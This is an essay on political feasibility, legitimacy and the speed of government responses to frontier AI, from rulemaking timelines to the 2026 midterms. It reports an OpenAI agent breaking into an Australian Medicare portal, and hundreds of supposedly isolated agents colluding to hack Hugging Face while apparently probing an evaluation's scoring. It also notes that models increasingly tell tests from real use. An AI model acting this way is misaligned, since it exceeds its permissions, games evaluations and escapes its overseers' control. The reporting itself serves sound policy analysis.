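# Can governments respond effectively and legitimately to rapid advances in AI?

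## What makes a government response feasible and legitimate

Frontier models are AI models at or near the highest level of capability available at the time. A few companies, called developers, train them and release new ones within months of each other. Governments respond by testing models before release, passing laws on what developers must do, and occasionally ordering a company to hold a model back. Any such response raises questions of political feasibility and state capacity, meaning whether the state can act soon enough and whether the action will work. It also raises questions of legitimacy, meaning whether the government body has the right to impose the measure on the company and whether the public should accept it.

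A hypothetical case raises questions of both feasibility and legitimacy. On a Monday, a developer tells the government that the model it plans to release on Friday can break into the control systems of electricity grids without human help. Officials have to find out whether the warning is correct, and only a handful of people in government could run the tests. They also have to find out whether any law lets them delay the release, and decide whom to tell. Grid operators need the warning, but attackers would benefit from it, and a legislature that learns of it only afterwards will ask why nobody informed it. Such a case is plausible, given that in June 2026 the US government issued an order against two Anthropic models.

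### Political feasibility

Majone (1975), in *On the notion of political feasibility*, objected to the loose use of "politically infeasible", which often means little more than "unpopular with people who matter". He wanted political analysts to identify the constraint a plan breaks, as people can when they call a plan technically or economically infeasible. He sorted political constraints into limited political resources, limits on how a policy may distribute its benefits and costs, and limits imposed by the institutional framework. He also warned against confusing feasibility with political cost. For example, losing donors would be a political cost to a president of delaying an AI release, while lacking the legal authority to delay it would be a constraint.

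*Political Feasibility* (Gilabert and Lawford-Smith, 2012) defines a state of affairs as feasible, roughly, if we could actually bring it about. Feasibility is then a relation between an agent, an action and an outcome in a particular historical setting, and it can be tested categorically or comparatively. *Understanding Political Feasibility* (Lawford-Smith, 2012) puts both tests in terms of probability. An outcome O passes the categorical test if some agent has an available action A that gives it any chance at all, or P(O | A) > 0. The comparative test treats feasibility as a matter of degree, equal to the probability of O given the best action open to any agent.

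In her example, a fruit-pickers' union can very probably harvest a vineyard's grapes before they spoil, while a lone picker has almost no chance. The categorical test counts both as feasible unless the lone picker's chance is set at exactly zero. The comparative test distinguishes between them, and she thinks it is more useful for politics. A yes-or-no test lenient enough to keep every good outcome that might still be possible will exclude almost nothing.

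Hard constraints rule an action out, while soft constraints only make it less likely. The laws of logic and nature are hard constraints for everyone at all times, but Lawford-Smith also counts "time-sensitive" ones, such as the absolute limit of a budget or a workforce after the usual efforts to get more. Soft constraints include the economic system, entrenched institutions, culture and other people's motives. If the government in the Monday case employs nobody who can test a model for the skill in question, and can borrow nobody by Friday, then testing is infeasible this week, however determined the minister is. Opposition from industry or a hostile committee chair is a soft constraint because it makes a new law less likely, but persuasion, bargaining or an election can reduce it.

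Calling something infeasible now is different from calling it infeasible at any time, and the two judgments call for different policies. Lawford-Smith gives the example of a person who speaks no Portuguese today but can enrol in a class today. Silva (2019) restates the point in *The Two-Dimensional Analysis of Feasibility*, saying that an outcome that is impossible at one time may be possible at another. A critic who says that the state cannot license frontier models (that is, forbid their development or release without official approval) may mean that no competent agency exists yet, which is a reason to start building one. But if the critic means that no agency could ever judge such models well, building one would waste money.

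Lawford-Smith argues that an outcome is not feasible merely because a long enough chain of future choices could reach it. One of her examples is the end of global poverty. Every country could take steps towards it, but no country controls the others. A worldwide licensing system for AI looks similar. She therefore ties each feasibility assessment to one named agent. The reluctance of others counts as a soft constraint on that agent, but the agent's own reluctance does not count at all. A cabinet may say that delaying the release is hard because parliament will refuse the money, but not because the cabinet itself would rather not delay it.

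David Wiens disputes this treatment of trying. In *Analyzing Feasibility Constraints* he objects that an analysis which assumes that agents try will miss whatever keeps them from trying. This gap matters for governments, since an official who never receives the Monday warning will not attempt anything. Silva also reports Wiens's argument that, because resources are finite, two measures may each be feasible alone but not together. Silva answers that one should first assess a single measure for a single agent, and consider combinations only when deciding what to do all things considered, just as people can say that they can bake a cake without checking whether they could cook every dish they like. That seems right for long-range planning. But with five days and one testing team, a government has to consider both questions at once, because the team can take up Monday's model only by setting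 another aside.

Political feasibility, in the sense that suits decisions about AI, is how likely a government is to adopt a measure and carry it out if someone seriously tries, given the actors, interests and institutions involved. Lawford-Smith adds that the result has to be more or less stable. By that standard, an order that a court voids a month later was less feasible than it seemed when it was issued.

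### Legitimacy

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Legitimacy* (2010) distinguishes two senses of legitimacy. In the descriptive or sociological sense, an authority is legitimate if people believe that it is. Max Weber traced this belief to tradition, faith in a leader, or trust in the legality of the system. In the normative sense, an authority is legitimate if its power is in fact justified, whatever people think. Public support and legal authority do not always go together. A government could pull a model from the market to general applause without any legal power to do so, and a court could uphold every act of an agency that the public detests.

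A legitimate decision can also be wrong. According to the encyclopedia, John Rawls held that institutions can be legitimate but unjust. Similarly, a lawful decision to let the Friday release go ahead would still have been the government's to make even if it turned out badly.

Joseph Raz argues that an authority is normally justified if people would act better on the reasons they already have by following its directives than by relying on their own judgement. A developer, for example, already has good reason not to release a model that would help people wreck power grids. An agency has legitimate authority over that decision, on Raz's test, if developers who obey it avoid such harm more reliably than developers who decide for themselves. That depends partly on who understands the model better, often the developer, and partly on whose judgement is less biased by an interest in releasing it,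 usually the agency's. An agency with no staff to test models has a weak claim to authority by this standard, however well its statute is written.

Raz's test leaves out voters. Scharpf (2003), in *Problem-Solving Effectiveness and Democratic Accountability in the EU*, distinguishes two grounds on which people in democracies accept government. Input legitimacy, or government by the people, comes from decisions that respond to what citizens want. A law on frontier models has input legitimacy if the legislators who pass it campaigned for such a law and will answer for it at the next election. Output legitimacy, or government for the people, comes from policies that solve common problems. A pre-release review (official testing before a model becomes available) has output legitimacy if it finds a flaw that would have let the model attack the power grid and the developer fixes that flaw.

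Schmidt (2013), in *Democracy and Legitimacy in the European Union Revisited*, uses the term throughput legitimacy for the quality of the process between public demands and policy results. The criteria are whether the process works well, officials account for what they do, citizens can see how decisions are made, and the process is open to civil society. An agency does well by these criteria if it publishes its testing method, hears the developer and outside experts, and gives written reasons that a court can examine. Schmidt and Wood (2019), in *Conceptualizing throughput legitimacy*, treat legality as a "hard" requirement underlying these criteria and trust as a "soft" one.

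Strength in one of the three does not always make up for weakness in another. Schmidt argues that good procedure does not make up for bad results or a lack of participation, while corrupt, biased or incompetent procedure damages a government's standing however good the results. It is less clear whether input and output can substitute for each other. Schmidt and Wood describe a literature in which good results can offset weak participation, citing Scharpf's earlier work. Scharpf himself took a stricter view in 2003, arguing that strength in one does not fully replace what is missing in the other. All of them wrote about the European Union, which has no directly elected government, so the concepts need some care when applied to a national government, which has less excuse for weak input.

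How much justification a measure needs depends on what it takes away. Scharpf argues that policies that cut into life, liberty or property need stronger grounds than policies that leave important interests alone. A government needs little justification to ask a developer to share test results voluntarily, but a good deal more to forbid a release that the company has spent heavily on and customers are waiting for.

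### State capacity and delegation

State capacity is a government's ability to carry out what it decides, through staff, money, information and organisation. *State capacity* (2025), a chapter published by LSE Press, argues that governing well requires the ability to implement and adapt policies as well as choose the right ones. Capacity is hard to observe directly because a state may leave much of it unused, so researchers infer it from signs such as tax revenue and the reach of the administration. An AI testing unit's headcount is a similarly indirect sign, and is weak evidence of whether the unit could examine an unfamiliar model within a working week.

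A legislature that lacks the time or knowledge to decide can delegate the decision, within limits, to an agency, an outside auditor or the AI company itself. Scharpf explains that delegation to an independent agency can be compatible with democracy because ordinary legislation sets the agency's purposes and the means it may use, and a later majority can reverse its choices or end its independence. He gives the European Central Bank as an example of weaker democratic control, since its mandate is set by treaty and can be changed only if the member states agree unanimously and all their parliaments ratify the change. For a technology that changes within months, a delegation that only a treaty can correct would be risky, because the first limits will probably contain mistakes.

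### Statutes, agency rules and executive orders

In the United States, the legal form of a decision determines whom it binds. A statute is a law that both houses of Congress pass and the president signs, or that two-thirds of each house vote to pass again after a veto. A statute can bind a company directly, within the limits of the Constitution.

An agency rule also binds companies, but only within the powers a statute has given the agency. The agency normally publishes a draft, takes public comments, responds to the main ones and issues a final text, which affected companies can challenge in court.

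An executive order is a written instruction from the president to the executive branch. The president can sign one in an afternoon, and it binds officials, but it can bind a company only where the Constitution or a statute already gives the president power over the matter. If the president in the Monday case declared without such power that all developers must pass a government test, the developer could ignore the declaration. An order telling a department to use a power that Congress has already granted could reach the company before Friday. Faster measures are also easier to reverse. The next president can revoke an executive order at once, whereas an agency generally has to repeat the rule-making procedure to withdraw a rule, and only Congress can repeal a statute.

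### How effectiveness and legitimacy come apart

A response to the Monday warning could succeed or fail on either count.

| | Lawful, with proper procedure | Unlawful |
|---|---|---|
| **Stops the danger** | An agency with a statutory power and a trained team tests the model by Thursday, finds the flaw and delays the release, with written reasons | The president orders the model withheld with no legal power to do so, and the developer obeys |
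| **Does not stop it** | A statute requires tests of every frontier model, but Congress has voted no money for testers, and the model comes out on Friday untested | An official without authority telephones the developer and demands a delay, and the developer refuses |

An unlawful order that people still obey has what the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy would class as effective or de facto authority, without the right to command. Such orders can be tempting in a crisis, but they can stop working once a court rules against them. In April 1952, during the Korean War, President Truman ordered his commerce secretary to seize the country's steel mills to head off a strike. The union called off the strike, and the mills largely kept working while the order's legality was unresolved. In June the Supreme Court held that Truman had no power to seize them, and the steelworkers walked out for more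 than seven weeks.

The unfunded statute's failure is harder to notice. Congress followed proper procedure in passing it, so it has input legitimacy, but it leaves the grid unprotected. It may even do harm if grid operators assume that somebody has tested the model.

Over time, feasibility and legitimacy tend to reinforce each other. Scharpf gives a practical reason why governments need legitimacy. People who accept a government's right to decide will comply against their own interest, even when they could easily evade the rule. Without that acceptance, the government becomes either ineffective or a police state. Public trust affects compliance in a similar way. Evading rules on frontier models can be very easy, because much of what officials know comes from the developers. The Monday case began when a company volunteered bad news, and a company that expects arbitrary treatment has a reason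 to volunteer less next time. Scharpf also warns that governments may undermine their legitimacy by leaving problems unsolved.

They can also conflict. More safeguards against the abuse of power generally mean more actors who can block a decision, and Scharpf infers that this reduces a government's capacity to act. He contrasts Britain, where a government with a majority meets few obstacles, with Germany, where many veto positions have made reform very difficult. He does not consider the British arrangement simply better, because freedom to act helps only if the government uses it wisely. Schmidt and Wood note that the requirements of good procedure, such as accountability, transparency and inclusiveness, also sometimes conflict with each other. The conflict in the Monday case is sharper than any of theirs, because publishing the full test results on Wednesday would show attackers where to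 look.

Some of this conflict comes from having to do everything in one week. A legislature can decide beforehand who may delay a release, on what evidence and for how long, and can fund the testers. Officials would then start on Monday with a mandate from elected representatives and testers ready to send. But the legislature would have to foresee the kind of danger well enough to write it into law, and finish before the models change again.

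## How long governments take and how fast AI changes

The officials in the Monday case have five days. Most government responses to AI take months or years, and developers release new models in the meantime. Legal scholars call this mismatch the pacing problem. *The Growing Gap Between Emerging Technologies and Legal-Ethical Oversight* (Marchant, Allenby and Herkert, 2011) collects essays on it from when the worry was nanotechnology, biotechnology and robotics. In the introduction, Andrew Askland uses privacy rules as his example. Regulators write them for a "snapshot" of a technology, which then changes in ways the wording doesn't cover, leaving some practices under obsolete rules and others under none. Askland argues that this damages the law itself, because judges and regulators cannot apply even a sound principle to facts they misunderstand.

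Acting sooner has a drawback too, which David Collingridge described in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980) and which is now called the Collingridge dilemma. Early in a technology's life, a government could easily change how it develops, but nobody yet knows what harm it will do. By the time the harm is clear, firms and customers depend on the technology, and changing it has become slow and expensive. Collingridge advised governments to prefer decisions they can easily correct once they learn they were wrong.

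The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a scientific review that more than 30 countries and international organisations helped to guide, describes a similar "evidence dilemma". AI capabilities change quickly, but evidence about their effects takes time to collect. A government that acts early may adopt measures that do not work, while waiting for conclusive evidence may leave people exposed to harm. Collingridge worried that the technology would become entrenched, and Bengio and colleagues add that an ineffective rule can too.

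Waiting may not produce good evidence either. Bengio and colleagues report an "evaluation gap", in which pre-release test results do not reliably predict how useful or risky a model will be in practice. Models have also become more likely to distinguish tests from real use. Some decisions cannot wait for better evidence, because nobody can recall a model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) once a developer has published them.

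### How long each step takes

A government response has six steps. Someone detects a problem, experts assess it, and a responsible person decides what to do about it. The law must then authorise the measure, and officials must put it into practice and enforce it against anyone who refuses to comply. Steps can overlap, and a legislature can complete some of them years in advance.

In Australia in 2026, most of the delay was in detecting an AI agent's breach of a government portal. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the case from emails and text messages that a minister tabled in parliament. An OpenAI agent, an AI system that carries out tasks on its own, was researching medical spending inside the company without the safeguards of OpenAI's public models. On 18 June (early on 19 June in eastern Australia), it broke into a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's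 public health insurance scheme, and retrieved public and non-public data. OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by 12 August, after reviewing billions of agent runs. It emailed Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, on 10 September, 83 days after the breach.

The email went to an inbox for tip-offs from the public, where nobody noticed it for almost 36 hours. Services Australia confirmed the vulnerability on 15 September, and the prime minister's office learned of the incident nine days after the email arrived. OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records, so the delay may have done little damage. According to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026), Prime Minister Anthony Albanese criticised the company for telling his government so late and said investigators would examine why the government's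 systems had missed the breach.

A legal deadline for reporting incidents could have removed most of the 29 days between 12 August and the email, but not much of the weeks before, when OpenAI itself had apparently not found the incident. Only better monitoring, at OpenAI or at Services Australia, would have shortened those weeks.

Assessment can be quick when the question is narrow. Services Australia took five days, including a weekend, to confirm a flaw in one portal. Assessing a whole field takes longer, and the findings become dated during review. Bengio and colleagues used evidence published before December 2025 for a report released in February 2026, a short gap for a document with more than 100 contributors.

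The European Union has taken far longer to establish legal authority over AI. The European Commission proposed the AI Act on 21 April 2021, and the Act entered into force on 1 August 2024. Duties for providers of general-purpose models, which include frontier models, began a year later. The Commission could enforce those duties only from 2 August 2026, more than five years after its proposal.

Most duties for high-risk uses, such as software that screens job applicants, were due to start on that same day, but an amending law postponed them. The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that the amending law had entered into force on 27 July, six days before the deadline. It moved the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027, or to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. The duties were postponed partly because the technical standards companies were supposed to follow were not ready.

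The long negotiation did have one benefit. The 2021 proposal contained no specific duties for general-purpose models, but the Parliament and the member states were still working on the text when ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, and they added such duties before agreeing on it. An Act passed in early 2022 would have done little to regulate the models that now cause most concern.

In the United States, much of this process has not begun. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026) describes several bills and drafts circulating in Congress in December 2026, with no clear agreement on what a final law should contain. If Congress gave an agency power over frontier models, the agency would still have to write rules. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) describes how long that can take. The White House may review a significant draft rule for up to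 90 days. The public then has 30 to 60 days to comment, or up to 180 for a complex rule. The White House may take another 90 days to review the final text.

With a 60-day comment period, the reviews and comments can therefore take 240 days, not counting the time for drafting and replying. If the agency wants to put the same questions to ten or more companies or people, it also needs approval under the Paperwork Reduction Act. The steps Mark and Scher list for this approval add up to 268 days (their own total of 208 leaves out the last 60-day review). Each new set of questions could require another approval, which is a problem when testers keep finding new things to ask about.

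Estimates of how long the whole rulemaking process takes vary widely. Legal Planet's *The Slow Pace of Rulemaking* (2016) reports a study by Public Citizen, an advocacy group, which found that an economically significant rule took about 2.5 years from its first listing in the government's regulatory agenda. The average at the Environmental Protection Agency was almost four years. The GAO, Congress's audit office, examined 16 rules in 2009 and found that they took about four years on average, ranging from about one year to nearly 14.

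The Cato Institute's *What Regulatory Ossification* disputes the view that rulemaking is paralyzed across government. It finds that the median rule took 13 months, although a few rules that agencies issued instantly pull that figure down, and it attributes long delays to particular agencies. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration averaged a decade for each of its four rules in the period studied, because it expected industry to resist and proceeded very deliberately. A first rule on frontier models would be expensive and contested by some of the richest companies in the world, so it would be unwise to plan on finishing it in 13 months.

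China has been much quicker. The Cyberspace Administration of China published draft rules on generative AI on 11 April 2023, and the final version took effect four months later, on 15 August. Its rules on "deep synthesis", which cover deepfakes, took effect just under a year after the draft. Rules on chatbots that imitate human companions took less than seven months, from December 2025 to July 2026.

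Legal form explains part of the difference. The Chinese measures are regulators' rules under existing laws, so the American agency rule is a fairer comparison than the AI Act. But no elected legislature can overturn the Chinese regulator's rules, and developers have little chance of defeating them in court. In Scharpf and Schmidt's terms, the regulator gains speed by operating with little input or throughput legitimacy. It does take comments, and the 2023 rules were milder than the draft, which would have required generated content to be true and accurate. The final text calls for providers to take effective measures to improve accuracy.

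### How fast capability grows

METR, an American research group that tests AI agents, measures progress by the length of the tasks that agents can complete. A model's 50% time horizon is how long a skilled human needs for tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing. In METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026), this horizon was 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, released in March 2023, and 214 minutes for GPT-5, released in August 2025. In May 2026, METR estimated a horizon of at least 16 hours for an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, but warned that it could not reliably measure longer horizons with its test tasks.

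The time horizon, the length of task that AI can complete half the time, doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2025. It has doubled faster since 2024. METR's January table gave a doubling time of 89 days, and later estimates by Anthropic and UK AISI, the British government's testing body, are close to four months. These figures come mostly from software tasks with a clear right answer, and succeeding half the time is a low standard for important work.

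A quantity that doubles every *d* months grows by a factor of 2^(t/d) over *t* months. The draft SAFE AI Act, an American bill, has an 18-month phase-in period. Over 18 months, a quantity grows by a factor of 2^(18/4), or about 23, if it doubles every four months, and by 2^(18/7), or about 6, if it doubles every seven. The table applies the formula to this and other intervals, as if each began today.

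| Interval | Length | Growth if doubling takes 4 months | Growth if doubling takes 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Review of one model | 30 days | 1.2 times | 1.1 times |
| Medicare breach to OpenAI's email | 83 days | 1.6 times | 1.3 times |
| Chinese generative AI rules, draft to force | 4 months | 2 times | 1.5 times |
| Median US rule (Cato Institute) | 13 months | 9.5 times | 3.6 times |
| Phase-in of a new law | 18 months | 23 times | 6 times |
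| Economically significant US rule (Public Citizen) | 30 months | 181 times | 20 times |

The lower rows depend heavily on the doubling time, and nobody knows whether either rate will last for 30 months. Bengio and colleagues think progress up to 2030 could plausibly slow because of shortages of data or energy, continue at its recent rate, or accelerate dramatically. The figure of 181 is best read as a sign that officials cannot know what models will be able to do when such a rule takes effect.

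A 23-fold increase would take a horizon of 16 hours to about 360 hours, or nine weeks of full-time human work, at the same 50% success rate. This does not mean that models would be 23 times as capable or as dangerous. Progress looks less dramatic on other measures. Epoch AI, a research organisation, combines results from many benchmarks into one index, and the best score on it has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. At that rate, the best score would rise by 21 points in 18 months, somewhat more than the 17-point gap between GPT-5 and GPT-6 Astra, which was released in September 2026.

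Risk often depends on whether a model can complete every step of a harmful task. A model that fails at the last step of an attack on a power grid may be little use to an attacker, but a slightly better one may succeed. Growth of 1.2 times that lets a model complete the last step could therefore matter far more than growth of 23 times in an unrelated skill. The danger also depends on who can use the model, how good its safeguards are, and whether grid operators have used similar models to find their own weaknesses first.

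The multiples do show how quickly a rule's assumptions may go out of date. A 30-day review of one finished model is little affected, because testers examine the same model throughout. A technical threshold fixed at the start of an 18-month phase-in is more likely to become outdated. The AI Act, for example, presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations. Bengio and colleagues find that improvements come increasingly from techniques applied after initial training and from extra computing power used while a model works out its answer. The computing used to work out answers does not count towards the threshold. The Commission can change the number without a new Act, which is the kind of easy correction that Collingridge recommended.

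### Whether governments are bound to be too slow

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that governments need to keep up with how AI is used, in places such as hospitals and banks, rather than with what it can do. In their view, a new model affects society only after people have built products on it and organisations have changed how they work. They expect this to take decades in many fields, especially where mistakes are dangerous and existing rules already slow adoption. The use of AI would then change much more slowly than METR's curve rises.

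The evidence on adoption is mixed. Bengio and colleagues report that at least 700 million people use leading AI systems every week and that AI has spread faster than the personal computer did, though use probably remains below 10% in much of Africa, Asia and Latin America. Some weekly users may also ask a chatbot only a few questions. For effects on employment or medical care, Narayanan and Kapoor's argument seems strong, and governments may well have years to watch the effects and make corrections.

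The argument that slow adoption gives governments time to respond is weaker for harms that do not need adoption. Nobody in Australia had adopted the agent that broke into the Medicare portal. OpenAI was running it internally, and it reached a government system through the internet. Cyberattacks by a developer's own agents, or by criminals who obtain a capable model, can come soon after the capability does, and defences may take longer. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of viruses and vaccines. AI could speed up the design of both, but a virus spreads by itself, while people have to manufacture and distribute vaccines and give them to one person at a time.

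Governments can also move quickly. On 30 March 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' personal data, ten days after a leak at ChatGPT. OpenAI blocked the service in Italy, made changes, and restored it about four weeks later. In January 2025 the same authority acted against the Chinese developer DeepSeek ten days after the release of its R1 model and two days after sending the company questions. The US government took three days to issue its June 2026 order against two Anthropic models. In 2008, American authorities arranged emergency loans to failing financial firms within days.

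The Italian authority acted quickly because the European Union had already completed the slow steps. The EU's data protection law had applied since 2018, and the authority already had staff, powers and a procedure for urgent cases. But that law covered personal data and would have been a poor tool against a model that could attack power grids. Enforcement was also uneven. OpenAI negotiated, while DeepSeek replied that it did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to it. DeepSeek had also published R1's weights, and no Italian order could recall the copies.

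The GAO explains that American agencies can also move faster in certain circumstances by issuing a final rule without first publishing a proposal. One ground is "good cause", which covers cases where the usual notice would be impracticable or against the public interest. Mark and Scher note that courts read this exception narrowly. A federal court accepted it for rules that stopped people who posed a security risk from holding pilots' licences, but another rejected it for the mask requirement on public transport during the COVID-19 pandemic. An agency that relies on the exception may save months, but a court may later strike down the rule.

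All these comparisons assume that AI keeps improving at roughly its present rate. Chan and colleagues think it could improve much faster. The group includes the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Jack Clark of Anthropic. They argue that AI systems able to do AI research would add to the research workforce, which would build better systems, which would add still more research labour. But new ideas also become harder to find, which slows progress.

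The balance depends on the returns to research effort, *r*. If *r* is below 1 once AI research is fully automated, progress fades. At exactly 1 it continues at a steady pace, and above 1 it accelerates. Chan and colleagues cite estimates by Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill of between 1.2 and 1.9 in three areas of AI research. They calculate that if *r* stayed in that range and nothing else held progress back, the pace of progress would rise tenfold within about a year and a half of full automation, so a year's progress at today's rate would take about five weeks.

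Several things might limit how much AI speeds up its own development. Researchers need computing power to test ideas, some tasks may be hard to automate, and a training run can take three months or more. Chan and colleagues describe the evidence on computing power as mixed and say they have no direct evidence on how much slow processes such as training would limit the pace. They also accept that automation has not yet raised productivity enough to start this acceleration. Much of the evidence that automation is advancing comes from the AI companies. Anthropic, for instance, reports that by August 2026 AI was doing 26% of its research and development work while people supervised only in broad terms, up from 1% in March. The case for acceleration is too uncertain to support a forecast, but a government that plans only for today's rate of change is assuming that acceleration won't happen.

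If the pace rose tenfold, a doubling time of four months would shrink to about 12 days. Growth during a 30-day review would be more than fivefold instead of 1.2-fold. By the end of the review, the developer might be using a much stronger model internally than the one under review. Chan and colleagues conclude that governments would have to prepare their measures in advance and activate them as evidence came in.

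Such a plan depends on governments detecting the acceleration, much of which could happen out of public view because developers use their newest systems internally first. Chan and colleagues therefore want governments to consider requiring companies to report how much of their research AI is doing and how fast their models are improving. In the Medicare case, the Australian government waited 83 days to learn what one internal agent had done. At ten times today's pace, AI would advance as much in 83 days as it now does in more than two years.

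## How political support for AI laws forms and what blocks it

Officials can activate prepared measures in an emergency only if a legislature has already passed them. By early December 2026, Congress had passed no general law on frontier models, despite a serious incident in July, public warnings from AI companies, and an election in which many candidates campaigned against the AI industry.

### How an issue becomes a law

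The political scientist John Kingdon interviewed officials, congressional staff and lobbyists in Washington in the late 1970s to find out why governments take up some issues and ignore others. In *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984) he described three "streams" that run largely independently. In the problem stream, people come to see a condition as something government should fix. In the policy stream, specialists draft and revise proposals, often for years before anyone in power asks for one. The politics stream consists of the national mood, pressure from organised interests, and turnover in Congress and the White House.

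A new law becomes likely when a recognized problem, a workable proposal and favorable political conditions come together. Kingdon called this a policy window. Usually someone who already has a proposal presents it as a solution to the current problem. Windows close quickly because attention moves on or politicians feel they have dealt with the problem, whether or not they have.

Thomas Birkland's *After Disaster* (1997) examines focusing events, which can open a window for policy change. He defined a focusing event as sudden, fairly rare, harmful or suggestive of worse harm to come, and concentrated on a particular place or group. The public and policymakers also learn of it at almost the same time, so officials have little chance to play it down before critics of existing policy start using it. Birkland found that the effect depends heavily on whether organised groups are there to press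 for change. Environmental groups were ready to do so after oil spills, but after hurricanes there were few advocates outside the professions that deal with them.

Kingdon explains how an issue gets attention better than he explains whether a bill survives. To explain a bill's survival, political scientists look at veto points, the places where one actor can stop a law. Ellen Immergut's *Health Politics* (1992) uses the idea to explain why doctors blocked more health insurance reforms in Switzerland than in Sweden. Swiss opponents of a bill could force a referendum, while Swedish opponents had no comparable veto point.

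An American bill normally has to get through five stages: committees, a House vote, a Senate where ending debate takes 60 of 100 votes, agreement between the chambers on one text, and the president. If it had a 70% chance at each stage, and the stages were independent, its chance of becoming law would be 0.7^5, or about 17%. The stages are not really independent, since a popular bill does better at all of them, but supporters still have to win at every stage, while opponents can concentrate on one.

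### From the Hugging Face breach to the elections

Between 11 and 13 July 2026, intruders broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which runs a platform where developers share AI models and data. The company disclosed the attack on 16 July, and four days later OpenAI found that its own agents had probably carried it out during a cybersecurity evaluation. METR, which investigated independently, reported on 26 August that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them had joined the attack. They seemed mainly to be trying to work out how the evaluation's scoring system worked.

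The breach meets only part of Birkland's definition. It was sudden and suggested that worse could follow, but nobody died, the direct victim was a technology company, and the most alarming details came out six weeks later. It still prompted bills in Congress. The law firm Crowell & Moring's survey *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) lists proposals to make developers liable for hacking by their AI agents and to require a "kill switch" to shut systems down.

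Pressure also came from inside the industry. Employees of AI companies published an open letter, and on 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for developers to "pace the frontier". President Trump rejected new regulation within days. He called the issue a "hoax" and wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a "STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT" (Roll Call, *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails*, 2026). House Speaker Mike Johnson said companies could regulate themselves and that a moratorium would make America lose its lead over China. Later that month Trump and six technology executives signed a voluntary accord.

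Some Republicans disagreed. The Senate majority leader, John Thune, was working on a bill with the Democrat Amy Klobuchar, and Senator Thom Tillis disputed the word "hoax", though he wanted industry to take the first step. But Republican senators barely discussed AI regulation at their policy lunch that week, and no bill had enough support to advance. In Kingdon's terms, Congress had a recognised problem and many competing proposals, but the politics stream was unfavourable to all of them.

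The elections of 3 November changed the politics stream. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports new Democratic majorities of at least 259 to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate. The new House members include Scott Wiener and Manny Rutinel, who wrote major AI laws as state legislators in California and Colorado. They arrive in January with proposals already drafted, much like the people Kingdon described.

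### What voters were voting about

*Voters fiercely reject data centers* (Nazzaro and Frazin) reports that 23% of voters in NBC's exit poll said data centres were "crucial" to their vote for Congress and another 33% called them a "major" factor. Crowell & Moring give the same combined figure, 56%, but for "AI and data centers". If the question joined the two, the result doesn't distinguish voters angry about electricity bills from those frightened of rogue AI agents.

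Other polls suggest that AI mattered less than that figure implies. Before the election, 44% of registered voters said AI was very important to their vote, compared with 84% for the economy, and AI ranked 11th of 16 issues (Pew Research Center, *Economy Ranks as Top Issue in Midterms for All Voters*, 2026). In an AP-NORC poll, about four in ten voters wanted new AI laws to be a high priority for the next Congress, compared with eight in ten for lowering the cost of living (Boston 25 News, *Voters want the next Congress to focus on costs and Iran*). After the vote, CBS News (2026) attributed the Democrats' win mainly to economic frustration and disapproval of Trump.

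Voters sided against data centre developers in nearly all the local ballot measures decided in 2026, but news reports disagree on how many measures there were. National Law Review's *Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026) gives the most reliable count. It lists 41 local measures in ten states on 3 November, all with final results, and voters chose new limits or requirements in 40 of them. Some early stories gave 33 because they relied on a tracker that was still missing about a dozen results on election night. *Election results 2026* (Chen, 2026) cites a higher count from Ballotpedia, which covers the whole year. Ballotpedia found at least 50 measures, of which 47 had been decided, 46 of them against developers. NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* gives a figure of 43 cities, which matches neither count.

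Headlines exaggerated what people had voted for in the data center ballot measures. The New Republic's *10 States With Data Centers on the Ballot All Voted to Ban* (2026) itself counted at least six localities that chose bans. Many other measures capped electricity demand, typically at 25 megawatts, or paused construction for a fixed time, such as 180 days. The one exception among the 41 measures was in Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected extra review of certain industrial projects. More than half of the measures were in Ohio, so the overall result is weak evidence of opinion in the country as a whole.

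None of these votes was about frontier models. Talking Points Memo's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (2026) describes its authors' August survey of 1,000 adults, in which 65% opposed data centres in their communities. Asked to explain why in their own words, 28% of respondents mentioned the environment, 15% their quality of life and 10% utility bills. Only 13% expressed distrust of AI or its industry. If a town limits a data centre's power supply, the developer can still train the same model elsewhere.

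A CNBC survey found that 52% of registered voters wanted companies to pause advanced AI development until Congress passed rules, while 32% wanted them to carry on. That majority is smaller than the one opposing local data centres, and Pew found Republicans much less likely than Democrats to care about AI when they vote. Congress seems to have noticed that data centres draw the stronger opposition. Six days after the election, the Senate voted 73 to 25 to advance a bill that would, among other things, protect electricity customers from data centre costs. No bill on frontier models had come close to such a vote.

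### What still blocks a federal law

Trump can veto any bill until January 2029, so a bill could pass both chambers comfortably and still fail. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of the votes in each chamber. If every member voted, and every Democrat voted in favour, supporters would need 11 Republican senators and 31 Republican members of the House. Ending debate in the Senate would take only four Republicans.

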